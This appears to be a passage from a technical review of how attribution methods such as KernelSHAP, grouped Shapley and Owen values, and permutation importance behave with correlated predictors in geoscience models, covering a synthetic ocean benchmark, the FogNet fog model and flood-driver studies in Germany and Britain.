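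KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of predictor subsets, and this sampling can itself make explanations unstable. With 1,000 or 5,000 model evaluations per map, repeated runs on the same network gave different scores. The scores settled at 10,000 evaluations, which the researchers then used throughout. With too few evaluations, researchers could mistake this noise for disagreement between networks.

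Average agreement with the truth did not fall as the correlation rose, although Krell and colleagues had expected it to, and with 1,000 maps it even increased at first. The researchers suggest that stronger correlation made the maps smoother and the prediction task easier, while leaving the original pattern of relationships in place. At the weakest level, the agreement scores formed a fairly narrow bell curve around their average. They spread out as the correlation rose, and widened sharply at the sixth level, where the recipe gives initially uncorrelated cells a correlation of 0.94. From there on, the best explanations were better than before, but there were also more poor ones. Input × Gradient and KernelSHAP showed the same pattern. The researchers plot the spread but do not quantify it.

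An unchanged average is of little use to someone with one network and one map to explain. Ten explanations could average a correlation of 0.6 with the truth because all ten are at 0.6, or because seven are at 0.9 and three are at −0.1. In the second case, a researcher without access to the truth could not tell whether their explanation was one of the seven or one of the three.

Part of the widening may come from measuring agreement as a correlation between two maps, which is less precise when the maps contain fewer independent regions. If the underlying correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the measured value is about 0.04 with 100 independent regions and 0.12 with 10. Strengthening the correlation among predictors everywhere probably reduces the number of independent regions, so some of the extra spread could appear even if the error in a typical cell stayed the same.

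### How much data removes the problem?

Larger training sets raised the average agreement with the true contributions and narrowed its spread. With a million maps, agreement was consistently high at every level of correlation, because the networks had enough examples in which neighbouring cells differed to learn each cell's separate contribution.

Climate scientists rarely have that much data. A thousand monthly maps cover 83 years, and a million would cover 83,000. The smallest training set, where the spread was widest, is therefore the closest in size to an observational record. A real record of the same length would hold less information, because ocean temperatures persist from month to month while the artificial maps are independent of one another. Climate simulations can supply far more maps, but a network trained on them learns the simulation's relationships.

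The target also contains no noise, so a small difference between two cells is far more informative than it would be in real data. In a noise-free version of the rain and greenness example, two months of data would be enough to solve for both weights exactly, whereas with noise a precise estimate took centuries of data. The result for a million maps shows that the networks can find the true function when the data determine it, but not how many noisy observations they would need.

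### Different networks or bad explanations?

A map of attribution scores can differ from the true contributions because the network learned a function other than the true one, or because the explanation describes the network badly. Krell and colleagues tried to separate these two causes with faithfulness tests, which compare the scores with the network's behaviour without using the true contributions.

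In one test they set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of those cells' scores. They repeated this 30 times per map and correlated the changes with the sums. In the other test they changed one cell at a time, replacing its value with the mean and with values half and one standard deviation above and below the mean. As the correlation between cells increased, faithfulness rose slightly at first and then stayed roughly level. The explanations therefore described the networks about as well at high correlation as at low correlation, even where they differed most from the true contributions.

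The researchers conclude that the networks had learned different functions with similar accuracy, making them different members of the Rashomon set. Consistent with this, they found that the scores became less concentrated on a few cells as correlation increased, even with large training sets, which suggests that the networks used more of the map.

The conclusion is plausible, but the faithfulness tests are weaker evidence than they look because both replace cells without regard to their neighbours, as KernelSHAP does. If a network were exactly additive, setting 50 cells to zero would change its output by the sum of their marginal scores, so the first test would give a perfect result at any level of correlation. The tests confirm that the scores describe how the network responds to an edited map, but they cannot show whether that response is related to its behaviour on realistic maps.

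### Agreement between retrained networks

In practice there is no true map to compare with, but anyone can retrain a network and compare the resulting explanations. Krell and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between how well the ten networks' explanations agreed with each other and how well they agreed with the truth. They propose treating disagreement between the networks' explanations as a warning that the explanations may be inaccurate.

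A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose each network's map of scores equals the true map plus an error that is independent of the truth and of the other networks' errors. If each map has a correlation of *ρ* with the truth, two of the maps have a correlation of

$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{map}_1,\text{map}_2)=\rho^2.$$

Networks that agree with each other at 0.64 would then agree with the truth at 0.8.

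Retrained networks can agree on inaccurate explanations if they share the same errors. Ridge regression, for example, gives the same weights on every run, so its explanations would agree perfectly even if they credited a proxy such as greenness. In Gikalo and colleagues' work, runs with different random seeds also agreed on a quantity that the data did not determine. Disagreement between retrained networks is therefore good evidence that the individual scores are unreliable, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are reliable. Krell and colleagues say that the relationship between agreement and accuracy needs testing on other data and other kinds of network.

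### Scoring blocks of cells

If networks differ mainly in which of several neighbouring cells they use, their scores should agree better for blocks of cells than for single cells. Suppose the true contributions of two neighbouring cells are 1 and 0. One network's scores for them are 0.7 and 0.3, and another's are 0.2 and 0.8. The scores for each cell differ, but both pairs add up to the true total of 1.

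Krell and colleagues tested this with superpixels, square blocks of cells that are each treated as one predictor. To save computing time, they used KernelSHAP on four of the ten networks in each setting. They tried blocks from 1 × 1 to 8 × 8 cells. Agreement with the true contributions rose substantially between 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, and tended to rise most in the strongly correlated datasets. Agreement between the networks improved in much the same way.

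Adding cells into blocks would improve agreement somewhat even if no credit were misassigned between neighbouring cells. When four neighbours have similar true contributions and independent errors, the errors partly cancel in the sum, and a cell-level agreement of 0.6 rises to 0.83 for the block. Larger gains in the more correlated datasets would be expected if credit were misassigned between neighbours, but smoother maps of true contributions could also produce them.

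Krell and colleagues computed the block scores in two ways. They ran KernelSHAP with each block as a single predictor, and they also ran it on individual cells and added up the scores in each block. The results were nearly identical. They take this as further evidence that correlation had not distorted the cell scores, since distortion should have made the totals differ from the direct calculation.

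However, an additive target makes the match almost inevitable. If a network is additive and the baseline is zero, a block's Shapley value is exactly the sum of its cells' values, however strongly the cells correlate. The block's value and the sum differ when cells inside the block interact with cells outside it. For the model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, with all three inputs equal to 1, each cell scores 1/3, so the first two sum to 0.67. Treated as one block, they score 0.5, because the output is divided equally between the block and the third cell. In an earlier study of a fog-forecasting network, Krell and other colleagues found large differences between scales.

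Using blocks also makes an explanation less detailed. On this grid, a 2 × 2 block measures about 2,200 by 2,500 km at the equator, so a reader could not tell from a high score which of two separate parts of the tropical Pacific contributed.

### When effects do not simply add up

Most physical processes involve interactions. For example, the rate of a chemical reaction between two gases is often proportional to the product of their concentrations. If the rate is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, Occlusion-1 gives each gas a score of 1, because removing either one stops the reaction. Input × Gradient also gives each a score of 1, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each 0.5. These methods performed almost identically on the benchmark, where each cell had a single true contribution. In this example, neither gas has a single true contribution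 to compare the scores with, because the reaction needs both.

Higgs and colleagues, citing Silva and Keller (2024), note that explanations in Earth science are hard to interpret because the models must represent nonlinear interactions between coupled processes. A map of scores can identify the inputs a prediction depends on without showing whether the model represents the process that connects them. Examining the network's internal features does not necessarily reveal this either. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) describes how researchers altered internal features of Aurora, a forecasting model adapted to air pollution, and observed how the forecast changed. Altering one feature changed nitrogen dioxide near what looked like emission hotspots, but these locations did not consistently match known cities or major sources.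 Aurora has no explicit emissions, transport or chemistry, so the researchers could not attribute such responses to a particular process.

Higgs and colleagues tested explanations on a system that does have interactions, the Lorenz-63 equations. Since the equations are known, they could calculate exactly how a small change in each variable affects the state a short time later. They then replaced the network's derivatives with these physical ones in the explanation methods' formulas, which gave each family of methods its own physical reference. With one exception, the sizes of the attribution scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the reference for the other family. If the benchmark had used only one of these references, the other family would have appeared wrong.

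The network of Higgs and colleagues explained 99.99% of the variance, yet its explanations agreed least with the physical references in the stable parts of the system, where its forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. This is compatible with the finding of Krell and colleagues that more accurate networks gave better explanations, because they compared networks trained on different amounts of data, while Higgs and colleagues compared different situations within one network. High overall accuracy is a useful sign that a network has come close to the true function, but an accurate forecast on a particular day is only weak evidence that the explanation for that day is right.

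### Other limits of the benchmark

Krell and colleagues raised all the correlations together, whereas real ones differ in strength and sign. Their method also weakens negative correlations before making them positive. For example, a correlation of −0.5 between two regions, such as opposite ends of a climate oscillation, becomes −0.35 at the first level and about −0.08 at the second. The researchers checked that correlation increased overall. They suggest strengthening individual long-distance links in future tests and would also like to try finer grids, where neighbouring cells are more alike.

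The results may not carry over to convolutional networks, which are common in work with maps and satellite images. These networks slide small filters across the input and combine neighbouring cells from the first layer on, so the score of a single cell may mean less. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) introduces a separate benchmark for them. The network has to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of an image. The true contributions are known because every pixel of a circle counts towards the answer "circles" and every pixel of a square counts against it. The network was right more than 99% of the time, but some explanation methods could not distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Because this benchmark does not vary the correlation between pixels, the effect that Krell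 and colleagues measured remains untested for convolutional networks.

Every ocean cell in the temperature benchmark contributes to the outcome through its own function, so the test cannot show whether a method credits predictors that are unrelated to the outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that test problems can make explanation methods look better than they are when the informative features are also the ones that tend to get high scores. It also notes that attribution methods systematically credit suppressors, which are predictors that carry no information about the outcome but help a model correct another predictor. Suppose wind makes a rain gauge read too low by an amount *W* that is unrelated to the rainfall. The best model of true rainfall adds *W* back to the reading, so wind receives a score of *W*. That score is correct by the benchmark's definition, but it does not mean that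 windy days are wetter.

The definition of the truth also settles in advance which kind of Shapley value can do well. *C*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is a marginal contribution, the effect of changing one cell while the others stay fixed. A conditional method shares credit among correlated cells, so it would lose marks even if its calculation were perfect. Suppose a map consists of many independent groups of *k* nearly identical cells, each cell's function is a straight line, and the slopes within a group have a correlation of *s*. The conditional method gives every cell in a group the same score, the group's average contribution. The correlation of these scores with the benchmark's truth is

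$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)s}{k}}.$$

For groups of four cells with unrelated slopes, this is 0.5. If the slopes have a correlation of 0.8, it rises to 0.92, so the similar functions of neighbouring cells in the original benchmark would reduce the penalty. The penalty would be severe at the highest correlation level if distant cells kept different functions. All 460 cells would then be near copies of one another, and the conditional scores would be almost the same everywhere and show hardly any of the true pattern. KernelSHAP's good results on the benchmark are therefore not evidence that marginal scores are better than conditional ones for questions about the information in the data.

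## What changes when correlated predictors are explained as a group?

A grouped explanation gives a single score to a set of predictors, such as rain and greenness or all the grid cells in a block. On the synthetic ocean maps, different networks' scores agreed more closely for blocks than for single cells. Different methods of calculating a group's score can give different results.

### Four ways to score a group

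The simplest is to add up the members' Shapley values, as Aas and colleagues proposed for clusters of dependent predictors:

$$\varphi_{\text{sum}}(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\varphi_i.$$

Joint permutation measures a group's importance to the model's accuracy. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define it as the rise in expected loss *L* when all the group's columns are shuffled in the same order:

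$$I(G)=\mathbb E\bigl[L(f(\tilde X_G,X_{-G}),Y)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[L(f(X),Y)\bigr].$$

Here *X̃*<sub>G</sub> is the shuffled group and *X*<sub>−G</sub> is the other predictors. Each month's rain stays with that month's greenness, so combinations within the group remain realistic, but combinations of the group with other predictors may not.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group as one player in the Shapley game. If 𝒢 is the set of *m* groups, the score of group *G* is

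$$\varphi_G=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{G\}}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{G\})-v(T)\bigr],$$

where *T* is a set of groups and *v*(*T*) is the model's average output when every predictor in those groups is known. The calculation is also much cheaper. Sorting fifteen predictors into five groups cuts the number of possible sets from 32,768 to 32.

The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, gives scores to single predictors while respecting the groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. For predictor *i* in group *G*,

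$$\text{Ow}_i=\sum_{T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{G\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|G|-|S|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup S)\bigr].$$

The first fraction weights the groups that came before, and the second weights the members of *G* that came before *i*. The Owen values within a group add up to φ<sub>G</sub>, so the method divides credit between groups first and then within them.

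### When adding and grouping disagree

The ordinary Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the predictors involved, while the grouped version divides it equally among the groups involved. In the earlier model *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, the first two inputs therefore score a total of 0.67 when explained separately and 0.5 when explained as one group. The Owen value splits that 0.5 equally between them, giving each 0.25, and gives the third input 0.5.

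Both procedures split an interaction between two predictors in different groups equally between those groups. Au and colleagues therefore suggest using the gap between the two totals to measure higher-order interactions across groups. However, the gap can miss some of these interactions, because both procedures also split an interaction among four predictors equally when two come from each group.

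With conditional Shapley values, correlation can produce a gap even in a linear model. Suppose a model uses only rain, but the researcher explains it with rain and two satellite greenness products. If all three are perfectly correlated and the prediction is 1 above the baseline, the conditional scores are as follows.

| Procedure | Rain | Each greenness product | Greenness in total |
|---|---|---|---|
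| Ordinary Shapley values, added up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Greenness as one player | 1/2 | none | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A third greenness product would raise the total in the first row to 3/4 and leave the other totals unchanged. Grouping therefore stops a variable from gaining credit just because several datasets measure it. Marginal scores would be 1 for rain and 0 for greenness in every row.

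Jullum and colleagues proved that the two totals agree for conditional values if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group. They also simulated cases that violate these conditions, using ten normally distributed predictors. In linear models, the gap between the totals grew with the correlation. Strong correlation within groups (0.87) had little effect on the gap as long as the correlation between groups was small.

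A nonlinear model with interactions across groups showed a large gap even when the predictors were independent. This result is puzzling because each of those interactions involved only two predictors, so the exact totals should have been equal. The researchers estimated the averages from 1,000 random draws, and sampling error may explain at least part of the gap.

### Rain and greenness as one group

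In the running example with a correlation of 0.95, rain and greenness are the only inputs, so as a group they receive the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline of zero under any Shapley procedure. The last two columns compare the sum of the scores from permuting each input alone with the score from permuting both together.

| Model | Group score at *P* = *V* = 1 | Group score at *P* = −1, *V* = 1 | Single permutation scores, added up | Joint permutation |
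|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *P* | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| *f* = *V* | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| *f* = (*P* + *V*)/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.95 |
| *f* = 2*P* − *V* | 1 | −3 | 9.7 | 2.1 |

All four models give the group the same score in a wet, green month, but on irrigated land during a drought their scores differ even in sign. Grouping hides the differences between the models only where the usual correlation holds. Over the original record, the group scores of *f* = *P* and *f* = *V* differ by *P* − *V*, which has a standard deviation of 0.32. On the irrigated field they differ by 2, more than six times that standard deviation. A researcher who checked grouped scores only on the original record could conclude that the models were interchangeable and then apply one of them to farmland where they are not.

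Permuting the two predictors together also removes most of the disagreement about importance. Adding their separate scores does not, even though all four models are linear, because the squared error contains products of the two predictors. Grouping also helps with refitting, since leaving out both predictors raises the mean squared error by 1, compared with 0.0975 for leaving out rain alone.

None of the group scores can show that greenness has no physical effect. A group score of 1 could come from member scores of 1 and 0, or of 2 and −1. Owen values do not help, because with a single group they equal the ordinary Shapley values. Opposite effects can also cancel within a group. In the random forests that Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues used to predict burned area, high greenness in earlier months was associated with more fire, while high current greenness was associated with less. A single signed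 score for "vegetation" could therefore be near zero even when both effects are strong.

### How the scale of the groups changed the explanation of a fog model

Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, found that the choice of groups could reverse the explanation of FogNet, a forecasting model. FogNet is a convolutional network that predicts whether visibility at an airport in Port Aransas, Texas, will be below 6,400 m 24 hours later. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, called channels, each with 32 × 32 cells. Most channels show one variable from a weather model at a particular height and time, such as the temperature at 950 millibars. Others use satellite measurements of sea surface temperature.

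The researchers explained the network at three scales. At the coarsest, they divided the channels into five physical groups:

1. wind
2. turbulence and specific humidity
3. temperature and relative humidity at different heights
4. surface moisture, visibility and vertical air motion
5. sea surface temperature and its differences from air temperature and dew point

At the middle scale, each channel was a separate predictor, and at the finest, the predictors were superpixels within each channel. The researchers used permutation importance at all three scales, measuring how much forecast skill fell on 2,229 test cases. For the five groups, they also retrained the network without each group and calculated Shapley values for forecast skill. Retraining without each input value in turn would have taken more than 786,432 hours, or about 90 years.

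Adding up the superpixel scores for each group ranked the group with surface moisture and vertical motion first and gave the temperature and humidity group a score near zero. Adding up the channel scores also ranked the moisture and motion group first. Shuffling whole groups ranked that group last and showed that temperature and humidity were clearly important. Someone who had seen only the superpixel scores might have removed the temperature and humidity profile from the model, but the whole-group results suggest that this would considerably reduce the model's skill.

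Krell and colleagues conclude that FogNet had learned large-scale patterns from the wind, turbulence and temperature groups. Their main example is a temperature inversion, in which air gets warmer with height. Inversions are critical to fog, but the temperature at one height is not enough to identify them.

That explanation is plausible, but simple redundancy could produce the same reversal. If a model averages 100 nearly identical channels, shuffling them one at a time gives squared-error scores that add up to only 0.02 times the signal's variance, while shuffling them together gives 2 times the variance. The pattern is the opposite when a model compares temperatures at two heights. Suppose the outcome is the difference between two standardised temperatures plus noise, the temperatures have a correlation of 0.95, and the model has learned the difference exactly. Shuffling either temperature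 alone raises the squared error by 2, but shuffling both together raises it by only 0.2. Low single scores with a high group score therefore suggest a signal spread over many inputs. FogNet could have spread its measure of an inversion over many heights, times and cells, but the permutation scores do not establish that it did. A more direct test would compare how the forecast changes when the whole profile is warmed equally and when only the difference between its top and bottom is changed.

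Another reason for caution is that the three methods ranked the five groups differently. Each superpixel run also took 80 hours, and the maps from three runs had little in common, although the ranking of the channel totals was fairly consistent.

The ranking also depended on which forecasts the researchers looked at. In about 96% of cases there was no fog, and over all cases the five groups had similar SHAP values. When FogNet predicted fog, the moisture and motion group pushed the forecast towards fog more than any other group did, although it had ranked last when the researchers shuffled whole groups.

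To explain single forecasts at the superpixel scale, they used PartitionSHAP, which calculates Owen values by repeatedly halving the input, and modified it to separate the channels before dividing each map. Owen values can credit correlated groups correctly only if the divisions keep correlated inputs together. Halving a map by its geometry does not ensure this, since the cut may run through a bank of moist air.

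Krell and colleagues recommend explaining a model at several scales and treating each result as the answer to a different question. A low superpixel score means that changing one small area had little effect, but the variable as a whole may still matter.

### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping predictors by type or by dependence. They note that there is no gold standard and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can be informative.

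Groups based on type or physical process are easy to interpret, but they often correlate with one another. In the FogNet data, a temperature inversion suppresses vertical mixing, which affects both wind and turbulence, so one weather event changes three of the five groups. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten predictors, with the second almost a copy of the first and the third nearly independent of both. Jointly shuffling each group gave scores of 2.64, 2.57 and 1.75. Retraining without each group gave −0.01, 0.00 and 1.01, because either of the first two groups could replace the other. Grouping was meant to solve this problem for individual predictors, but it recurred between the groups.

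Their remedy is to build the model one group at a time, always adding the group that improves it most, and to repeat this on different subsamples. In 100 repetitions, one group was chosen first 46 times and its near copy 54 times. The independent group always came second, and the other of these two was worth adding in only 15 cases. This shows the two groups are interchangeable, which a single ranking would hide.

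Clustering predictors by correlation keeps near copies in the same group but requires choosing a threshold. Suppose soil moisture has a correlation of 0.75 with both rain and greenness, which have a correlation of 0.56 with each other. The model uses only soil moisture, and all three predictors are one standard deviation above normal.

| Groups | Conditional score of greenness | Score of the rest |
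|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 0.29 | Soil moisture 0.43, rain 0.29 |
| Rain and soil moisture together | 0.38 | 0.62 for the pair |
| All three together | None of its own | 1 for the whole group |

The three predictors stay separate at a threshold of 0.8 and merge into one group at 0.5. At 0.7, the result depends on the clustering rule. All three merge if a predictor needs only one strong correlation to join a group, but soil moisture merges with just one of the others if every pair in a group must be strongly correlated. Greenness can therefore gain or lose a third of its score even though the model and the data are the same. Published thresholds also vary. An example in scikit-explain's *Permutation Importance* documentation uses a threshold of 0.6 to flag correlations.

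That software accompanies *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* (2024), in which Flora, Potvin and colleagues advise scoring predictors in groups because this reduces the effects of correlation and can give a more complete picture of the model. One of their datasets for predicting lightning has 36 predictors, with nine percentiles from each of four kinds of satellite and radar image. Grouping the percentiles by kind of image would give four scores that a forecaster could easily interpret. The four groups would still correlate, since all the images show the same storms.

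Clustering is also difficult for maps because, as Krell and colleagues point out, a correlation matrix suits relationships that hold across a whole dataset, such as the one between height and weight, but not patterns that appear in different parts of an image. Grouping by fixed spatial blocks is simpler but gives less detail about location.

### Scoring a block by its correlation with the output

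Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a group score called BlockCIR that does not require running the model again. They centre each predictor and the model's output, multiply them for each observation and add the products over the group. If *N*<sub>G</sub> is the sum of these products over all observations and *D*<sub>G</sub> the sum of their sizes without signs, the score is

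$$\text{CIR}(G)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{N_G}{D_G}\right).$$

A score of 1 means the group always moves with the output, 0 means it always moves against the output, and 0.5 means the two directions balance. The paper defines *D*<sub>G</sub> in two ways, which give different values when members of a group move in opposite directions.

The score measures how strongly a predictor is associated with the output, not whether the model uses it. If the model uses only rain (*f* = *P*) and rain has a correlation of 0.8 with greenness, rain scores 1 but greenness still scores 0.97. Sengupta and colleagues warn that the scores describe associations, not causes. In a test with known importances, the scores from their single-predictor version had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the true importances, and that version failed on a wave-shaped relationship.

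### Dropping correlated predictors

Many researchers prefer to keep one predictor from each correlated group and delete the rest before training. Hunt and Turner (2023), in *Using interpretable gradient-boosted decision-tree ensembles to uncover novel dynamical relationships*, did this in a study of 242 low-pressure systems, the storms that bring most of the South Asian monsoon's rain. They trained boosted trees to predict how the storms grow, move and produce rain, and began with 43 predictors.

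First they looked for pairs of predictors that shared more than half their variance (*r*² > 0.5, or a correlation above about 0.71). They removed six predictors, including a flag for whether the storm was over land, which largely duplicated the storm's position and the fraction of land around it. They kept some pairs that exceeded the limit, such as land fraction and latitude, because the two describe different physical properties.

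Next, they trained a model on each remaining predictor alone and replaced its input with each of the other predictors in turn. If the altered model still explained at least half the variance of the original model, they considered the two predictors redundant and dropped the one with the smaller average SHAP value in the full model. This removed, for example, one of two soil moisture layers. But they chose which predictor to drop based on SHAP values from a model trained on both, where the split of credit between the two can be arbitrary.

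Hunt and Turner found that two measures of large-scale instability, based on north–south differences in wind and humidity, mattered little for storm growth. They acknowledge that these measures may partly correlate with others, such as cloud cover, but are "fairly sure" of the result because both measures survived the pruning. This is weaker support than it seems, because pruning only compares predictors in pairs. Suppose there are four independent standardised predictors and a fifth equal to half their sum. The fifth has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of the others, so it survives the pruning, even though the four together determine it completely. Its attribution score could then be zero even if it were the physical cause.

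A limit of 0.71 also leaves considerable correlation between predictors. If rain and greenness had a correlation of 0.7, both would be kept. When both are one standard deviation above normal, conditional SHAP would still give greenness 35% of the credit in the model *f* = *P*.

After pruning, the attribution scores no longer cover the deleted predictors, and a remaining predictor can receive their credit, as greenness did when rain was removed. Listing the deleted predictors beside each remaining one would make this clear to readers.

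### Replacing predictors with principal components

Principal component analysis replaces correlated predictors with uncorrelated combinations of them. For standardised rain and greenness these are, apart from scaling, the average *C* = (*P* + *V*)/2 and the half-difference *D* = (*P* − *V*)/2. The four models in the running example become

$$P=C+D,\qquad V=C-D,\qquad \frac{P+V}{2}=C,\qquad 2P-V=C+3D.$$

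All four models give *C* the same weight and differ only in the weight they give *D*. If the researcher keeps both components, they therefore separate what the data determine well from what the data determine poorly. When the predictors are normally distributed, the components are also independent, so marginal and conditional scores agree.

Researchers often keep only the components with the most variance. At a correlation of 0.95, *C* contains 97.5% of the variance, and dropping *D* lowers the best possible *R*² only from 0.50 to 0.49. But a model trained on *C* alone predicts 0 for the irrigated field in a drought, where the true average is −1. The loss can be much worse, because the analysis doesn't use the outcome. If the two predictors were temperatures at different heights, *D* would contain all the information about an inversion, so a fog model trained on *C* alone would have none.

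Au and colleagues also note that principal components are hard to interpret because they are not sparse. With fifteen predictors, each component is usually a mixture of all fifteen. Dividing a component's score among its predictors by weight does not recover their separate contributions. In a month with *P* = *V* = 1, it would give rain and greenness 0.5 each in all four models, including the two that each use only one of them.

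## How stable are driver rankings in studies of real floods, rivers and vegetation?

Researchers can test a ranking of flood predictors on real data by changing the algorithm, the region or the predictors and seeing which findings remain. Schmidt, Heße and colleagues (2020) did this in *Challenges in applying machine learning models for hydrological inference*, using 29,248 floods between 1950 and 2010 in 374 German catchments (areas of land that each drain to a river gauge).

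### German floods under three algorithms

The researchers divided the floods into eight datasets, one for each combination of four regions and two seasons, summer and winter. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on each dataset to predict flood size. The predictors included precipitation, soil moisture and temperature on the flood day and over the preceding week, along with fixed catchment attributes such as slope and land cover. They calculated permutation importance for every predictor and rescaled the scores so that each model's added up to 100%.

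The three algorithms predicted similar flood sizes but relied on different predictors.

| | Random forest | Neural network | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied mainly on | Precipitation and catchment attributes | Soil moisture | Precipitation and catchment attributes |
| Importance of precipitation from south to north | Falls | Generally falls | Falls |
| Importance of catchment attributes from south to north | Rises | Falls | Patchy |
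| Importance of soil moisture | Peaks in Region 3 | Peaks in Region 3 | Peaks in Region 3 |

The decline in precipitation's importance towards the north makes physical sense. Southern Germany is steep, so rain reaches the rivers quickly, while in the flatter north more of it soaks into the ground first. In both the random forest and the network, rain on the flood day and the day before also mattered more in the south. But Schmidt and colleagues could not connect the soil moisture peak to any common hydrological explanation, even though it appeared in all three algorithms. The seasonal patterns had nothing in common across the algorithms.

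Schmidt and colleagues conclude that equifinality affects machine learning as it does traditional hydrological models. Their comparison is a reason not to trust a single ranking, but it does not show that the algorithms learned different mechanisms. The soil moisture values came from a hydrological model driven by weather data, so they partly reflect earlier rain. A neural network that relies on soil moisture and a random forest that relies on rain may therefore be using much of the same information.

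The researchers also prepared the predictors differently for each model. They removed weak predictors from the random forest and converted the regression's predictors to principal components, but did neither for the network. Removing predictors matters because the rain windows overlap, and permutation scores shrink when a model spreads one signal over several nearly identical predictors. Rain could therefore score lower in the network even if the network relies on it as much as the forest does.

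### British floods predicted from a map reference

In *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) kept the algorithm fixed and changed the predictors. They used data on 6,934 winter floods from 134 British catchments with little human influence. Each flood exceeded the 99th percentile of flow at its gauge. They trained random forests on floods from 1969 to 2010 to predict peak daily flow divided by catchment area, then tested them on floods from 2011 to 2021.

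They added the predictors in six stages:

1. latitude and longitude
2. the weather pattern on the flood day, one of 30 types of pressure map used by the UK Met Office
3. the weather patterns on the three previous days
4. fixed catchment attributes, including area, maximum elevation and the aridity index, which is potential evapotranspiration divided by rainfall
5. rain, temperature and potential evapotranspiration on the flood day
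6. rainfall totals that extend back one to three days

For a seventh set, Ford and colleagues left out the coordinates and weather patterns and then removed collinear predictors. They trained all seven versions for the whole country and for each of eight regions, which made 63 models.

In the national model, latitude and longitude alone gave an *R*² of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for the sixth set of predictors and 0.83 for the pruned seventh set. The model using only coordinates had no rainfall data, and it predicted the same flow for every flood at a given gauge because a catchment's coordinates never change. At least 66% of the variance in the test floods therefore lay between catchments. The same catchments appear in the training and test data, so the forest could do well by learning how large floods usually are at each gauge.

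Coordinates have no physical effect on a river, but they are proxies for everything that differs between places such as western Scotland and eastern England, including rainfall, slope and rock type. Dropping them barely reduced the model's performance because other predictors contain the same information. Ford and colleagues suggest that the aridity index, the highest-ranked predictor in the pruned national model, then represented some of the spatial differences that the coordinates had captured.

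They consider aridity easier to interpret physically, which is reasonable because a wetter catchment is more likely to have saturated soil when a storm arrives. But aridity is constant within each catchment, so the model could use it partly to identify catchments that share other properties. The pruned model's high *R*² does not distinguish between these explanations. Higgs and colleagues similarly note that a model whose predictors were chosen by their attribution scores can keep its skill without reflecting the right mechanism, particularly when the discarded predictors correlate with the retained ones.

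Ranking aridity and rainfall together also mixes two kinds of differences between floods. Aridity can help explain why floods are larger in one catchment than in another, while rain on the day can help explain why one flood was larger than the previous one at the same gauge. If the researchers had subtracted each catchment's average flood before training, aridity's score could no longer have reflected differences between those averages. Schmidt and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using aridity and mean annual precipitation as control variables and leaving both out of their ranking.

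Adding predictors in stages shows how much each group adds to the earlier ones, but the result depends on the order. Coordinates raise *R*² by 0.66 when added first. When added last, they raise it by only about 0.01, assuming the pruned set can represent a model without coordinates. Averaging over both orders, as a Shapley value would, assigns 0.335 to coordinates and 0.505 to all other predictors, but none of these figures measures a physical effect of location.

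The order in which Ford and colleagues added predictors also matters for interpreting the weather patterns. One pattern, a deep low south-east of Iceland, occurred on 19% of flood days, yet adding the patterns generally did not improve the predictions. They conclude that the patterns provide little information beyond rainfall and other local measurements. But they added the patterns before the rainfall data, so overlap with rainfall cannot explain why accuracy did not improve at that stage. The dataset contains only flood days, so a pattern could make floods more likely without helping to predict which floods are largest.

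### National and regional rankings

In the pruned national model, aridity ranked first, rain on the flood day ranked second, and the rainfall total that included the previous day ranked third. Rankings were broadly similar in the models for south-west and north-west England and the adjoining parts of Wales, although the total that included the previous day's rain was more important. Terrain and temperature were also more important in the south-western model. In south-east England and in central and eastern England, fixed attributes such as area, elevation and the baseflow index (the share of river flow that comes from slowly released water) ranked higher.

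A plausible physical reason for this difference is that much of central and eastern England lies on permeable chalk, where floods depend more on groundwater than on a single day's rain. However, the model for that region had an *R*² of only 0.33, so its ranking is weak evidence about what controls floods there. Ford and colleagues note that the predictors do not adequately represent groundwater storage.

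Rankings can also differ between regions that respond to rain and aridity in the same way. In a linear model, the average size of a predictor's scores is the size of its weight times its average distance from the mean. If aridity varies a quarter as much within a region as across the country, its scores in a regional model will be, on average, a quarter the size of those in a national model with the same weight.

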